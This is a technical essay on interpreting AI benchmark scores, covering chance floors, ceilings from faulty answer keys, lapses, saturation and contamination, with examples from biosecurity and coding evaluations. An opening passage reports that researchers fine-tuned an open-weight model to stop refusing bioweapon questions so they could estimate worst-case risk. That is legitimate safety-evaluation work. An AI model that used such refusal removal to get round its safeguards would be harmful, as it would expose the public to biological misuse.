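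In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on questions about creating biological threats that required long written answers. The human expert baseline was roughly 20%. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After they trained it to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and gave it access to a web browser, it scored above the experts. Some of the gain came from added skill, so the difference does not measure refusal alone. But an evaluator who took the 0 as a capability score would have put the model at the bottom of the curve. Since gpt-oss has open weights, anyone with the means can remove its refusals, so the score without refusals is the one to use for estimating harm.

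### How the format sets the floor

Two tests of the same knowledge can have very different floors. The table gives the expected score of a system without the skill, assuming it picks uniformly at random wherever it has to guess.

| Format | Floor |
|---|---|
| One right answer among 4 options | 0.25 |
| One right answer among 10 options | 0.10 |
| 5 true/false statements, scored one by one | 0.50 |
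| 5 true/false statements, all-or-nothing | 0.031 (1/32) |
| 10 true/false statements, all-or-nothing | 0.001 (1/1,024) |
| One right answer among 4 options, best of 4 independent attempts | 0.68 |
| 10 equal subtasks, 2 of which any system can do | 0.20 |
| Pass/fail agent task | near 0 |

The floor can be even higher than 0.50. If two of the five statements are true and three are false, a model that marks everything false scores 0.60.

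The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory troubleshooting, uses all-or-nothing scoring. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must mark all the correct ones and no others. Random marking would succeed one time in 16 on a question with 4 statements and one time in 1,024 on a question with 10. Experts scored only 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but that is far above the chance floor.

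In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions from an earlier version to people with little biology training, who had up to 90 minutes for each question. They scored 5.1% with the internet but no AI, and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI scored 22.2%.

All-or-nothing scoring makes such differences look larger than the differences in knowledge behind them. If every question had five statements and each person judged each statement independently with accuracy u, the score would be u⁵. The novices' 5.1% would then correspond to judging 55% of the statements correctly, and the experts' 22.2% to 74%. The experts' score is more than four times the novices', but the experts would be only 19 percentage points more accurate on each statement. Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit by measuring edit distance, the number of marks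 a person would have to add or remove to reach the right set. Random marking of five statements leaves 2.5 errors on average, so the uninformed level on this scale is 2.5, compared with a score of nearly zero under all-or-nothing scoring.

Written answers have no chance rate, but their floor may still be well above zero. If a scoring rubric gives three of its ten points for generic content, such as including a control sample and keeping records, any fluent answer earns 0.30. Material supplied with the task can have a similar effect. In a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers think this happened because they had given both groups the published paper that describes the method, which turned a search problem into a reading exercise. A score of 0.58 on this task is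 what a novice gets with the paper in hand, whereas on the VCT it would be more than twice the expert average. (Success without AI is also a floor of harm, a separate quantity.)

Two of the four language models that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same task also refused most or all of the prompts. The scoring counted each refusal as 0, which lowered the models' average.

In agent tasks, a model works through many steps with software tools and usually either passes or fails. Random commands almost never break into a network, so the floor is close to zero. Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss and OpenAI's o3 on five simulated networks, and every model scored 0% unless it received hints. These scores put all the models on the flat left-hand part of the curve without ranking them. Giving credit for subtasks can separate the models, but it raises the floor if some subtasks are trivial.

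Versions of a benchmark with the same name can have different chance floors. ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty laboratory protocols, was originally a multiple-choice test. The model in the System-1 audit scored 53.7% on it, or 0.40 after correcting for chance. Wallace and colleagues used a version with short written answers and compared models with an expert baseline of 54%. Comparing 53.7% directly with 54% would suggest that the audited model matched the experts, but the experts had no options to choose from.

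Chandak and colleagues had a model answer difficult mathematics problems and compared several scoring methods with a rule-based check of its written answers. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave the model credit for problems it got wrong when it had to write its own answer. Agreement was 0.97 when a small language model compared the written answers with a reference answer. Grading written answers this way also removes the guessing floor, provided that the grading model rarely accepts a wrong answer.

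### Measuring the floor

An evaluator can measure a floor directly by hiding the question, as in the experiments above, or by testing a system known to lack the skill. Ideally, that system would be good at everything else, which makes it hard to find. A tiny or untrained model has no virology knowledge, but it also cannot exploit cues in the options, so it will score close to 1/k even if a more capable model that also lacked virology knowledge would score much higher.

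O'Brien and colleagues built something close to this while studying whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data with documents about dangerous biology filtered out. General ability stayed about the same after filtering. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the ordinary model scored 52.8% and the most strongly filtered one 39.9%. To check whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less familiar with multiple-choice tests, the researchers trained one of them and the ordinary model further on almost 100,000 multiple-choice items. Both improved by only about two points on the robust questions.

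The filtered model's score of 39.9%, corrected for a chance rate of 0.25, suggests that it can answer a fifth of the questions without guessing. But when O'Brien and colleagues removed the list of options from the prompt and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer separately, the filtered models scored at about chance, which suggests they could answer almost none of them. That format is harder, so it may fail to detect some knowledge. Still, the result supports an effective floor of about 0.40 for a model of this size on the original test, or slightly less if the filtering left some knowledge behind. For much larger models, the options-only scores of 50% to 55% suggest a higher floor, though probably one below those scores, because the models may have used real biology to pick out the right option.

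The choice of floor matters even for a strong model. The audited model's chance-adjusted score of 0.80 on these questions drops to 0.75 if the floor is 0.40 and to 0.70 if it is 0.50. The choice matters more when the anchors have low scores. In the two-anchor example, raising the floor from 0.25 to 0.35 moves the crossing from 2.44 to 1.97, nearly six months earlier. At a floor of 0.40, the weaker model's score equals the floor, and the formula has no solution. Instead of measuring the floor, one can estimate it from the scores along with the rest of the curve, but Fei and colleagues note that guessing parameters fitted to single questions are usually poorly determined.

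### Why a score near the floor says little

Even if an evaluator knows the floor exactly, scores close to it are hard to interpret. On 200 four-option questions, the standard error of a random guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or 0.031, so about 95% of guessers will score between 0.19 and 0.31. A model has to score about 0.30 before a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects pure guessing. If the model's true accuracy is 0.30, the test will reject guessing only about half the time. Raising that rate to 80% takes roughly 480 questions.

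The error is much larger on the capability scale, because the curve is nearly flat at the bottom. On the two-anchor curve with a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 1, one unit of capability is a year of progress. A model that scores 0.60 on 200 questions has a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.67, or capabilities from 0.90 to 1.65. A model that scores 0.30 has an interval of 0.24 to 0.36. The upper end corresponds to a capability of −0.34, but the lower end is below the floor, so the capability interval has no lower limit. With 800 questions, the capability interval would run from −2.35 to −0.73, which is still more than a year and a half wide.

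A lower floor does not necessarily make it easier to tell a weak model from a guesser. Suppose a test has 200 questions with five true/false statements each, and a weak model judges each statement correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the model's expected score is 0.078 and a guesser's is 0.031, a gap of 3.8 times the standard error of the guesser's score. If the evaluator scores the 1,000 statements separately, the expected scores are 0.60 and 0.50, a gap of 6.3 standard errors. Scoring by statement separates the two more clearly despite a floor sixteen times as high, because all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers, which make up most of a weak model's answers.

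An inability argument depends on the upper end of the interval. The model that scored 0.30 could be anywhere below −0.34, and that whole range is well below the crossing at 2.44. A low score can therefore show that a model is far from a threshold without showing how far. This bound holds only if the model tried to answer, and gpt-oss's score of 0 on the written biology questions gave no bound.

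## The upper asymptote: wrong answer keys, occasional failures and saturation

Strong models often level off below a perfect score. Some benchmarks contain faulty items (an item is one question or task), on which correct solutions are marked wrong because the answer key is wrong or the scoring tests are too strict. Models also occasionally fail items they can normally do. Either cause lowers the ceiling, d. Even when d = 1, scores can bunch together at the top because the benchmark has no hard items left, which is called saturation.

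If a share f of the items is faulty, and a strong model passes a share m of those anyway, the ceiling is

d = 1 − f(1 − m)

The earlier example, in which 5% of the keys were wrong and the ceiling was 0.95, assumed m = 0, but m can be well above zero. For example, if none of a question's four options is right, a model that picks one at random still matches the key a quarter of the time.

The lapse rate, λ, is the share of trials that fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In an exam, someone who loses concentration may still guess, so with k options the ceiling is 1 − λ(1 − 1/k). With four options and a lapse rate of 10%, the ceiling is 0.925 and the floor stays at 0.25. A software agent that crashes scores 0 on that trial, so crashes, like refusals, lower both the floor and the ceiling.

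A test can saturate even if its answer key has no errors and models never fail on questions they can usually answer. Suppose every question has a slope of 2, a midpoint of 1, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. A model with capability 3 scores 0.982 and a model with capability 4 scores 0.998, a difference of about three questions in 200. If the midpoint were 3.5 instead, the same two models would score 0.27 and 0.73.

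| Cause | Failures in repeated runs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | The same items every time | Repair or remove the items |
| Lapses | Different items each time | Allow retries, fix the test conditions |
| Saturation | Few, mostly on the hardest items | Add harder items |

Repeated runs can separate faults in the benchmark from lapses by the model. If a model lapses independently on 5% of trials and attempts 500 easy tasks five times each, it will fail about 113 of them at least once, but it will almost certainly not fail any of them all five times. It will fail every time on a task whose scoring test is impossible to pass.

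Real failures are harder to sort by cause. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks with time limits. In Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Mythos Preview averaged 82% over five attempts at each task. Anthropic argued that the time limits could hide gains in ability because scores also depend on unrelated factors, such as how fast the servers produce text. It then used a newer version of the benchmark, which fixes some of the tasks, and raised the limits to four hours, roughly four times the original. Mythos Preview's score rose to 92.1%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%.

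The two models therefore had 11% and 9% fewer successes under the original conditions than under the new ones. A lower ceiling would produce such similar proportions. However, Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limits together, so the figures do not show how much of the loss came from faulty items. Time limits also affect harder tasks more, because those tasks take longer. If a model runs out of time on the same long tasks in every run, those tasks will look faulty.

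Grader failures can also lower scores. Anthropic found that the language model it had used to grade answers sometimes failed to produce a properly formatted verdict. This had lowered scores on the part of LAB-Bench that tests reading figures from biology papers, so the company switched to a newer grader.

### Finding faulty items from models' answers

Because checking thousands of answer keys by hand is slow, Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones do. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three are four-option tests of science and mathematics. In the other four, the model picks the best of two or four responses to a prompt.

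They first removed 137 items whose most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 on which all the generative models gave the same answer. Most of the 1,685 were items that every model got right, so they could not help rank the models. That left 19,164 items.

Next, to build a scale of ability, Land and Bikel took the 16,300 items on which models that were stronger overall tended to do better. They fixed c at the chance rate (0.5 or 0.25) and d at 1, then estimated each model's ability, each item's midpoint and one slope for each of the benchmarks' 32 subsets. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted all 19,164 items one at a time, with a, b, c and d free. Fitting everything at once would have meant estimating about 80,000 parameters.

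The free fits gave 12,357 items a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 items a ceiling below 0.001. The ceilings were a poor guide to which items to check first because so many were nearly tied at both ends. Some were also wrong. One mislabelled item got a ceiling of 0.73, which makes it look mostly sound, but it got a ceiling of 0 when Land and Bikel started the search from a falling curve instead of a rising one. Fitting software improves a starting guess in small steps, so it can stop at a local minimum, where any small change makes the fit worse but a better solution exists further away. A benchmark's ceiling is the average of its items' ceilings, so errors like this carry over into d.

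Land and Bikel's solution was to stop estimating the ceiling of each item. They fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and compared how probable the two curves made the models' actual answers. With d = 0, the four-parameter logistic becomes

y = c(1 − σ(a(x − b)))

which falls from c towards zero as ability rises. If this curve fits better, the stronger models are rejecting the key's answer. It fitted better for 874 items, about 5% of the total.

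To check the results, they had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer key was right, after showing it other models' arguments for and against. Excluding items it called subjective, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled, compared with 87% when items were ranked by their freely fitted ceilings. It judged 81% of all 874 flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But there are more than 18,000 unflagged items, so that 3% is about 550 problem items, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. The method therefore finds only a little over half of the problem items, and is better suited to choosing which items to review than to measuring d.

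The method detects strong models' disagreement with the keys, and GPT-5.4 is also one of those models. Removing its answers and refitting left the ranking almost unchanged, but strong models may share the same mistakes. Six of the 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, were among the 874, although Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA's expert-written keys were right. On these six items, weak models seem to guess while strong models settle on the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern of answers as a wrong key.

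A low fitted ceiling may also mean only that the item is too hard for every model tested so far. An analyst who treats such items as faulty will set d too low, which can make a threshold crossing appear too late or not at all. The method also needs many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 items were mislabelled, compared to 85% for 15 models and 71% for seven.

The share of flagged items was below 1% in the grade-school and competition mathematics tests but 32% in the hardest chat subset of RM-Bench, one of the tests of picking the better response. In that subset, the correct response is deliberately short, and the incorrect one is detailed but contains planted errors. Some strong models may choose the incorrect response because it is more detailed, so some of the flagged answer keys may be correct. Either way, no single default value, such as d = 0.95, would suit both kinds of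 test.

### What happened when people checked the items

FrontierMath originally contained 350 very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Experts reviewed the flags, and Epoch AI released a second version in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original set.

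If no correct solution could have passed any of those 147 problems, the original ceiling was 0.58. It was probably higher, because a model can sometimes guess what a badly stated problem was meant to ask. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected set, while their rankings stayed broadly the same. A low ceiling has this effect because it compresses scores without changing their order. Stable rankings are therefore no evidence that a threshold crossing is right.

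Suppose an anchor study tied some threshold to a score of 0.50 on the original version, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 0.58. If the ceiling rises to 1 and nothing else changes, the same capability gives a score of 0.50/0.58, or 0.86. An evaluator who kept the threshold at 0.50 on the corrected test would put the crossing 1.8/a units too early.

Two audits of SWE-bench Verified reached quite different results. The benchmark has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of an issue, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark, and also applying it to problems that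 only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. Their overall range of 5% to 10% implies a ceiling between 0.90 and 0.95.

Eight months later, OpenAI published a larger audit. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, its staff picked out 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

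- In 35.5%, the tests insist on details that a correct solution need not have. One problem's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous faults.

Those 59.4% come to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them legitimately, the ceiling would be about 84%. Anthropic later reported a score above that for Mythos Preview, 93.9% averaged over five attempts, though the ceiling had looked plausible when the best score was 80.9%.

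### Scores above the supposed ceiling

A score of 93.9% leaves about 30 failures per attempt. Even if all of them were on flawed problems, Mythos Preview must have passed about 51 of the 82, so m was at least 0.63.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. It could have solved them through contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions were in its training data. In one problem, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later release of the software had added it. OpenAI also prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall problems from the benchmark, and each reproduced some of the original text or code.

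Land and Bikel saw a similar sign in Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to rate responses. It agreed with 78% of the keys their method had flagged, while similar models agreed with 38%. They could not inspect its training data, so the reason is unknown. Still, a score above the ceiling for an honest solver is a useful warning that a model may have learned the errors in a key, since it gets credit for repeating them.

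However, flawed problems are not always impossible. OpenAI's reviewers described the flawed problems they found as "extremely difficult or impossible", and the selection included problems that o3 sometimes solved. A stronger model may guess a function's name from the conventions of the surrounding code, or write a thorough fix that happens to cover the extra features.

Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain Mythos Preview's gains. Its researchers used detectors to flag answers that might have come from memory, and removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark on that basis. This narrowed the model's lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview also scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI found much less contamination in that test, so the gain supports the view that the model is better. But the filter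 tests whether memory explains the lead over an earlier model, and does not address how any model passes the flawed problems OpenAI found in its audit. Anthropic also notes that the results are consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder problems the detectors flagged.

An audit therefore gives f but not m, and d depends on both. Models will also differ in m, depending on what they have memorized and how well they guess, so no single d fits them all. Removing the flawed items is safer than lowering the ceiling to allow for them. On the 418 problems that remain after removing the 82 that OpenAI flagged, the ceiling should be close to 1 apart from lapses. Contamination may still inflate scores on those problems, but a model can pass them without having seen the answers.

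The next table shows why the exact ceiling matters. It converts the scores of Opus 4.6 (80.8%) and Mythos Preview into capability, using a floor of 0, a midpoint of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Assumed ceiling | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.94 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.84 | 3.2 | none | none |

The gain between the same two scores is 1.3 units if the ceiling is 1 and 5.0 units if it is 0.94. Even within Brand and Denain's range, the highest ceiling gives a gain of 2.7 units, and Mythos Preview's score exceeds the lowest.

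The ceiling also depends on which problems an evaluator can run. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its systems, for instance because their tests need network access. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI calculates that including them could lower a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller because some system had already solved 11 of the 16. Other developers have left out different numbers of problems, so their published scores may have different ceilings.

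Analysts can also estimate the ceiling from the trend in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted growth curves to the record score over time on five benchmarks, using models released up to December 2025. The fitted ceiling was 94% for MMLU and 104% for HumanEval, a coding test with a maximum score of 100%. For two mathematics tests, a straight line with no ceiling fitted best. For GPQA Diamond, an S-curve with a ceiling of 92% fitted far better than a straight line, but GPT-5.4 (92.8%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.3%) and Mythos Preview (94.5%) have all scored above that ceiling. Each fit used between seven and ten data points, and a temporary slowdown in so few points can look like a ceiling.

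### How much capability one point covers

Scores near the ceiling are as hard to interpret as scores near the floor, even for an evaluator who knows d exactly. The crossing formula, with a score s in place of τ, gives a model's capability. Its derivative with respect to s is (1/a)·[1/(s − c) + 1/(d − s)], and adding the two fractions gives

dx/ds = (d − c)/(a(s − c)(d − s))

This is how much capability changes per unit of score. It is smallest halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and grows without limit as the score approaches either.

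With c = 0.25 and d = 0.95, dx/ds at a score of 0.60, the halfway point, is 0.70/(0.35 × 0.35 × a), or 5.7/a. At 0.93 it is 0.70/(0.68 × 0.02 × a), or 51.5/a, nine times as much. On the two-anchor curve with these asymptotes, a is 1.01 and one unit of capability is a year of progress, so one percentage point of score corresponds to about three weeks of progress at 0.60 and about six months at 0.93.

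Sampling error is smaller at high scores, but not by enough to compensate for the flatter curve near the ceiling. With 200 questions, the standard error is 0.035 at a score of 0.60 and 0.018 at 0.93. At 0.60, the 95% interval still spans about nine months of progress, as it did with a ceiling of 1. At 0.93, the interval is 0.89 to 0.97. The lower end corresponds to a capability of 3.7, but the upper end is above the ceiling. The score therefore puts no upper limit on the model's capability and cannot support an inability argument.

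GPQA Diamond has reached this state. In Anthropic's comparison, four leading models score between 91.3% and 94.5% on its 198 questions. At the top of that range, the 95% margin of error is about 3.2 points either way, as large as the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the error somewhat, since they all answer the same questions. But each model gets only about 11 to 17 questions wrong, some perhaps because of faulty answer keys, so few questions can distinguish the models.

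Adding more questions of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. If a model scores 0.93 and the ceiling is 0.95, the test needs more than 625 questions before the interval for the model's capability has any upper limit. It needs about 4,400 to estimate that capability as precisely as 200 questions would on a harder test with the same slope and asymptotes, on which the model scored 0.60.

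## Fixing the asymptotes or estimating them

An analyst can fix the floor and ceiling of a curve in advance, estimate them along with the slope and midpoint, or combine the two. Perception researchers usually fix them. Treutwein and Strasburger note that the standard choices are the chance rate for guessing and zero or a small constant for lapses, and that researchers often don't check how well these values hold.

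Fixing an asymptote at the wrong value causes bias, an average error that more data does not remove. Estimating the asymptotes can remove this bias, but it increases the variance, which is how widely the results would scatter across repeats of the study.

### The options in numbers

Suppose the true curve is the two-anchor curve with a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 0.95, which crosses the threshold of 0.80 at x = 2.57. Four models with capabilities −1, 0, 1 and 2 each answer 200 questions, and their expected scores are 0.31, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.72. The analyst fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. The table gives approximate standard errors for the crossing (in years) and the ceiling (in score units), assuming that any parameter the analyst fixes is set to its true value.

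| Treatment of the asymptotes | Standard error of the crossing | Standard error of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Both fixed | 0.25 | none |
| Floor free, ceiling fixed | 0.32 | none |
| Floor fixed, ceiling free | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Both free | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Floor fixed, ceiling under a prior | 0.26 | 0.049 |
| Floor fixed, ceiling shared with 200 easy questions | 0.25 | 0.015 |

Fixing both asymptotes leaves only the slope and midpoint to estimate, so two anchors are enough and the variance is lowest. The bias depends on how wrong the fixed values are. If the analyst sets the ceiling at 1 instead of 0.95, the estimated crossing is 2.50 on average, about four weeks too early. But if the true curve is the two-anchor curve with a ceiling of 0.82, the same fit gives 2.68 instead of 3.83, nearly fourteen months too early.

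Estimating the ceiling while fixing the floor makes sense when a test's guessing rate is known but nobody has checked its answer key, but it requires models that score near the ceiling. Here the strongest model scores 0.72, and the ceiling's standard error is a third of the scoring range. Estimating the floor instead adds much less uncertainty, because the weakest model scores close to the floor and the threshold is far above it.

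When the true ceiling is 0.95, estimating the ceiling instead of fixing it at 1 removes the four-week bias but adds months of scatter. By mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, estimating it is better only above roughly 15,000 questions per anchor. When the true ceiling is 0.82, estimating it gives a standard error of about six years, which is large enough that many repetitions of the study would find no crossing. Neither method works when the threshold is that close to the ceiling and no model has scored near it.

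If both asymptotes are estimated, the curve has four unknown parameters. With three anchors, infinitely many curves fit the data exactly. With four, the curve can usually still match every score exactly, so the parameters absorb all the sampling error and no data remain to test the curve's shape. A fifth anchor provides one spare data point, but how much it helps depends on where it lies. A fifth model at x = −2 would lower the standard error of the crossing only from 1.04 to 0.81, while one at x = 5 would lower it to about 0.3. On this timescale, however, the model at x = 5 would arrive more than two years after the crossing that the analyst wants to predict.

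These anchors are also more precise than most harm studies can provide. The AI group in Hong and colleagues' study had 77 people. If each anchor came from a trial with that many people instead of from 200 questions, every standard error for the crossing would be about 1.6 times as large.

An analyst can also let the ceiling vary only within bounds, or give it a prior, which is a probability distribution over its plausible values before seeing the data. The table uses a prior centred on 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05. After the fit, the standard deviation is 0.049, so the four anchors add almost no information about the ceiling. The low variance of the crossing comes from the prior, and a prior centred on the wrong value will bias the crossing much as a wrong fixed value would. But with a prior, unlike a fixed ceiling, the analyst has to state how uncertain the ceiling is, and the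 interval for the crossing includes that uncertainty.

Sharing one ceiling across several data sets works if at least one of them reaches it. For the last row of the table, a strong model also answers 200 questions so easy that it should fail them only through lapses or faulty answer keys. It fails about ten, which gives a precise estimate of the ceiling and brings the crossing's standard error back to 0.25. This approach assumes that easy and hard questions have the same ceiling.

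### Simulated observers who lapse

Perception researchers have tested several of these options on simulated data, where they know the right answer. Wichmann and Hill (2001) begin with an observer who has to say which of two displays contains a faint stimulus, so guessing gives a floor of 0.5. The observer completes 50 trials at each of six stimulus strengths and makes no errors at the highest strength until the last trial, when they blink, guess and get it wrong. The score at that strength falls from 1.00 to 0.98. This one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the ceiling is fixed at 1, but the slope barely changes, to 1.062, if the ceiling is estimated.

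One error has this effect because, under the curve fitted before the blink, the chance of an error at that strength is about 3 in 10¹⁵. A curve that makes an observed event so improbable can't be the maximum likelihood fit. With the ceiling fixed, the only way to make the error more probable is to make the curve shallower.

To see how much this matters in ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated observers with true ceilings from 1 down to 0.95. They placed the six strengths in seven patterns and used between 120 and 960 trials in total. They fitted each data set twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it free to vary between 0.94 and 1. They repeated each combination 2,000 times, which made 672,000 simulations.

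With the ceiling fixed at 1, the estimated threshold was off by up to about 8% of the range of stimulus strengths, and the slope was up to 30% too low. With the bounded free ceiling, the largest threshold error was about 4%, and the estimates were essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials. With 120 trials, the slope estimates from the free fits were slightly too steep. Freeing the ceiling also made the estimates less precise in some of the patterns, but it did little harm where it was not needed.

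In the fits with a fixed ceiling, adding trials narrowed the confidence intervals but did not reduce the bias, so at 960 trials the 95% interval often excluded the true value.

Wichmann and Hill also tried fixing the ceiling slightly below 1. This worked when the assumed value was within about 0.01 of the truth. However, one of them, who regularly fitted such curves to real data, found lapse estimates from 0 to 0.05 even for a single observer, so no fixed value would have been close enough. They recommended estimating the ceiling within bounds instead.

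The bounds are themselves an assumption, and researchers have chosen different ones. *A model of audio–visual motion integration during active self-movement* capped the lapse rate at 0.02. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allowed up to 0.1, because elderly people and neurological patients may be less attentive. Wichmann and Hill thought an observer with a lapse rate above 0.06 needed encouragement or replacement. Capping the lapse rate at 0.06 keeps the ceiling at or above 0.94, which would have excluded the much lower ceilings that some AI benchmarks, such as the original FrontierMath, probably had.

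Wichmann and Hill's result also concerns a relative threshold, halfway between the floor and the ceiling. They acknowledge that the fitted lapse rate is usually a poor estimate of the true one, since lapses are rare and most are indistinguishable from noise. This didn't matter for their purpose, because they let the ceiling vary only to get better estimates of thresholds and slopes. But estimating an absolute harm threshold close to the ceiling requires a good estimate of the ceiling as well.

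### Why the slope and ceiling trade off

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the test and confirmed that assuming no lapses causes serious bias. But he could not reproduce the finding that letting the lapse rate vary removes this bias. When he followed Wichmann and Hill's recommendation, both thresholds and slopes were still significantly and systematically biased. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, he adds that this happened especially when an adaptive method chose each stimulus based on the observer's earlier answers.

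Both results therefore indicate that fixing the ceiling at 1 is unsafe when observers lapse. They differ on whether estimating it within bounds is enough, which depends on whether the data contain information about the ceiling.

The problem is one of identifiability, meaning whether the data can tell one set of parameter values from another. It is worst at the bottom of the curve. There, σ(z) is almost equal to e^z, so the four-parameter logistic becomes

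y ≈ c + (d − c)·e^(−ab)·e^(ax)

Near the floor c, the ceiling d and midpoint b affect the curve only through the product (d − c)·e^(−ab), where a is the slope. If an analyst halves the distance from floor to ceiling and moves the midpoint left by ln(2)/a, this part of the curve stays the same. If all the anchors lie near the floor, the analyst cannot tell a high ceiling with a late midpoint from a low ceiling with an early one, however precise the anchors are. Further up, the curve bends and the two cases begin to separate, but a change in slope can hide much of the difference.

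*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a page from Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting such curves, gives an example with 3,000 simulated trials. The simulated observer's true curve has a floor of 0.5, a ceiling of 1, a midpoint of 0 and a slope of 1. The trials are spread evenly over five stimulus strengths from −1 to 1, and the observer gets 85% right at the highest strength. The best-fitting curve has a ceiling of 0.934, a midpoint of −0.29 and a slope of 1.27. Curves with ceilings of 1 and 0.90 fit about equally well, and all three curves nearly coincide within the tested range.

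With the fitted values, the crossing formula shows that the true curve reaches a score of 0.75, which is inside the tested range, at a strength of 0, and the best fit reaches it at −0.05. For a score of 0.90, which is outside the range, the true curve reaches it at 1.39, the best fit at 1.65, and the curve with a ceiling of 0.90 never does. Between strengths of −1 and 1, the true curve and the best fit differ by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the standard error of one to two points at each strength.

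After the 3,000 trials, the plausible range for the lapse rate was only slightly narrower than under the prior. By default, the program reported the most probable value of each parameter separately, and because the parameters are strongly correlated, the curve drawn from those values visibly missed the data. An analyst should therefore plot any reported curve against the anchors before using it, though a good match does not show that the parameters are right.

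Schütt and colleagues (2016) note that no finite number of trials fully constrains the parameters. Bayesian methods, which combine a prior with the data, keep the whole range of plausible curves instead of only the best one. That range shows how uncertain the crossing is, but the method doesn't reduce the uncertainty unless the prior contains real knowledge.

### Getting information about the asymptotes

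The direct remedy is to collect data where the curve is flat. The Palamedes page recommends "free trials", in which the stimulus is so strong that any error is almost certainly a lapse. The equivalent for a benchmark is a set of very easy questions in the same format, run with the same software and time limits. A strong model's failures on them would reveal crashes, unreadable answers, needless refusals and wrong answer keys, although wrong keys could be more or less common among the hard questions.

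A handful of easy questions is not enough to estimate a lapse rate precisely. *Psychophysics with children* used 16 easy catch trials to check whether participants were paying attention. One error implied a lapse rate of 12.5%, and two implied 25%. The rate is double the share of errors because a participant who lapses still guesses right half the time. Sixteen trials therefore cannot distinguish a lapse rate of 2% from one of 5%.

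*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* restricts the term "lapse" to errors that would remain at the asymptote, because errors on the easiest stimuli tested can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. The study included lapse parameters only when they improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. This rule sensibly avoids needless parameters, but it can mislead an analyst who has no data near the ceiling. Curves with and without a low ceiling will then fit equally well, so the comparison will favour the simpler curve, with a ceiling of 1, whether or not that is the true ceiling.

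Adaptive testing can make the shortage worse. A method for finding one threshold places most trials near it, so Kuss and colleagues (2005) advise against using those trials to estimate the complete curve. Prins warns that bias persists, and may grow, if a researcher later frees the lapse rate, which the method was not designed to measure. An adaptive benchmark that gives each model questions close to its ability has the same weakness, because it avoids the very easy questions that reveal lapses.

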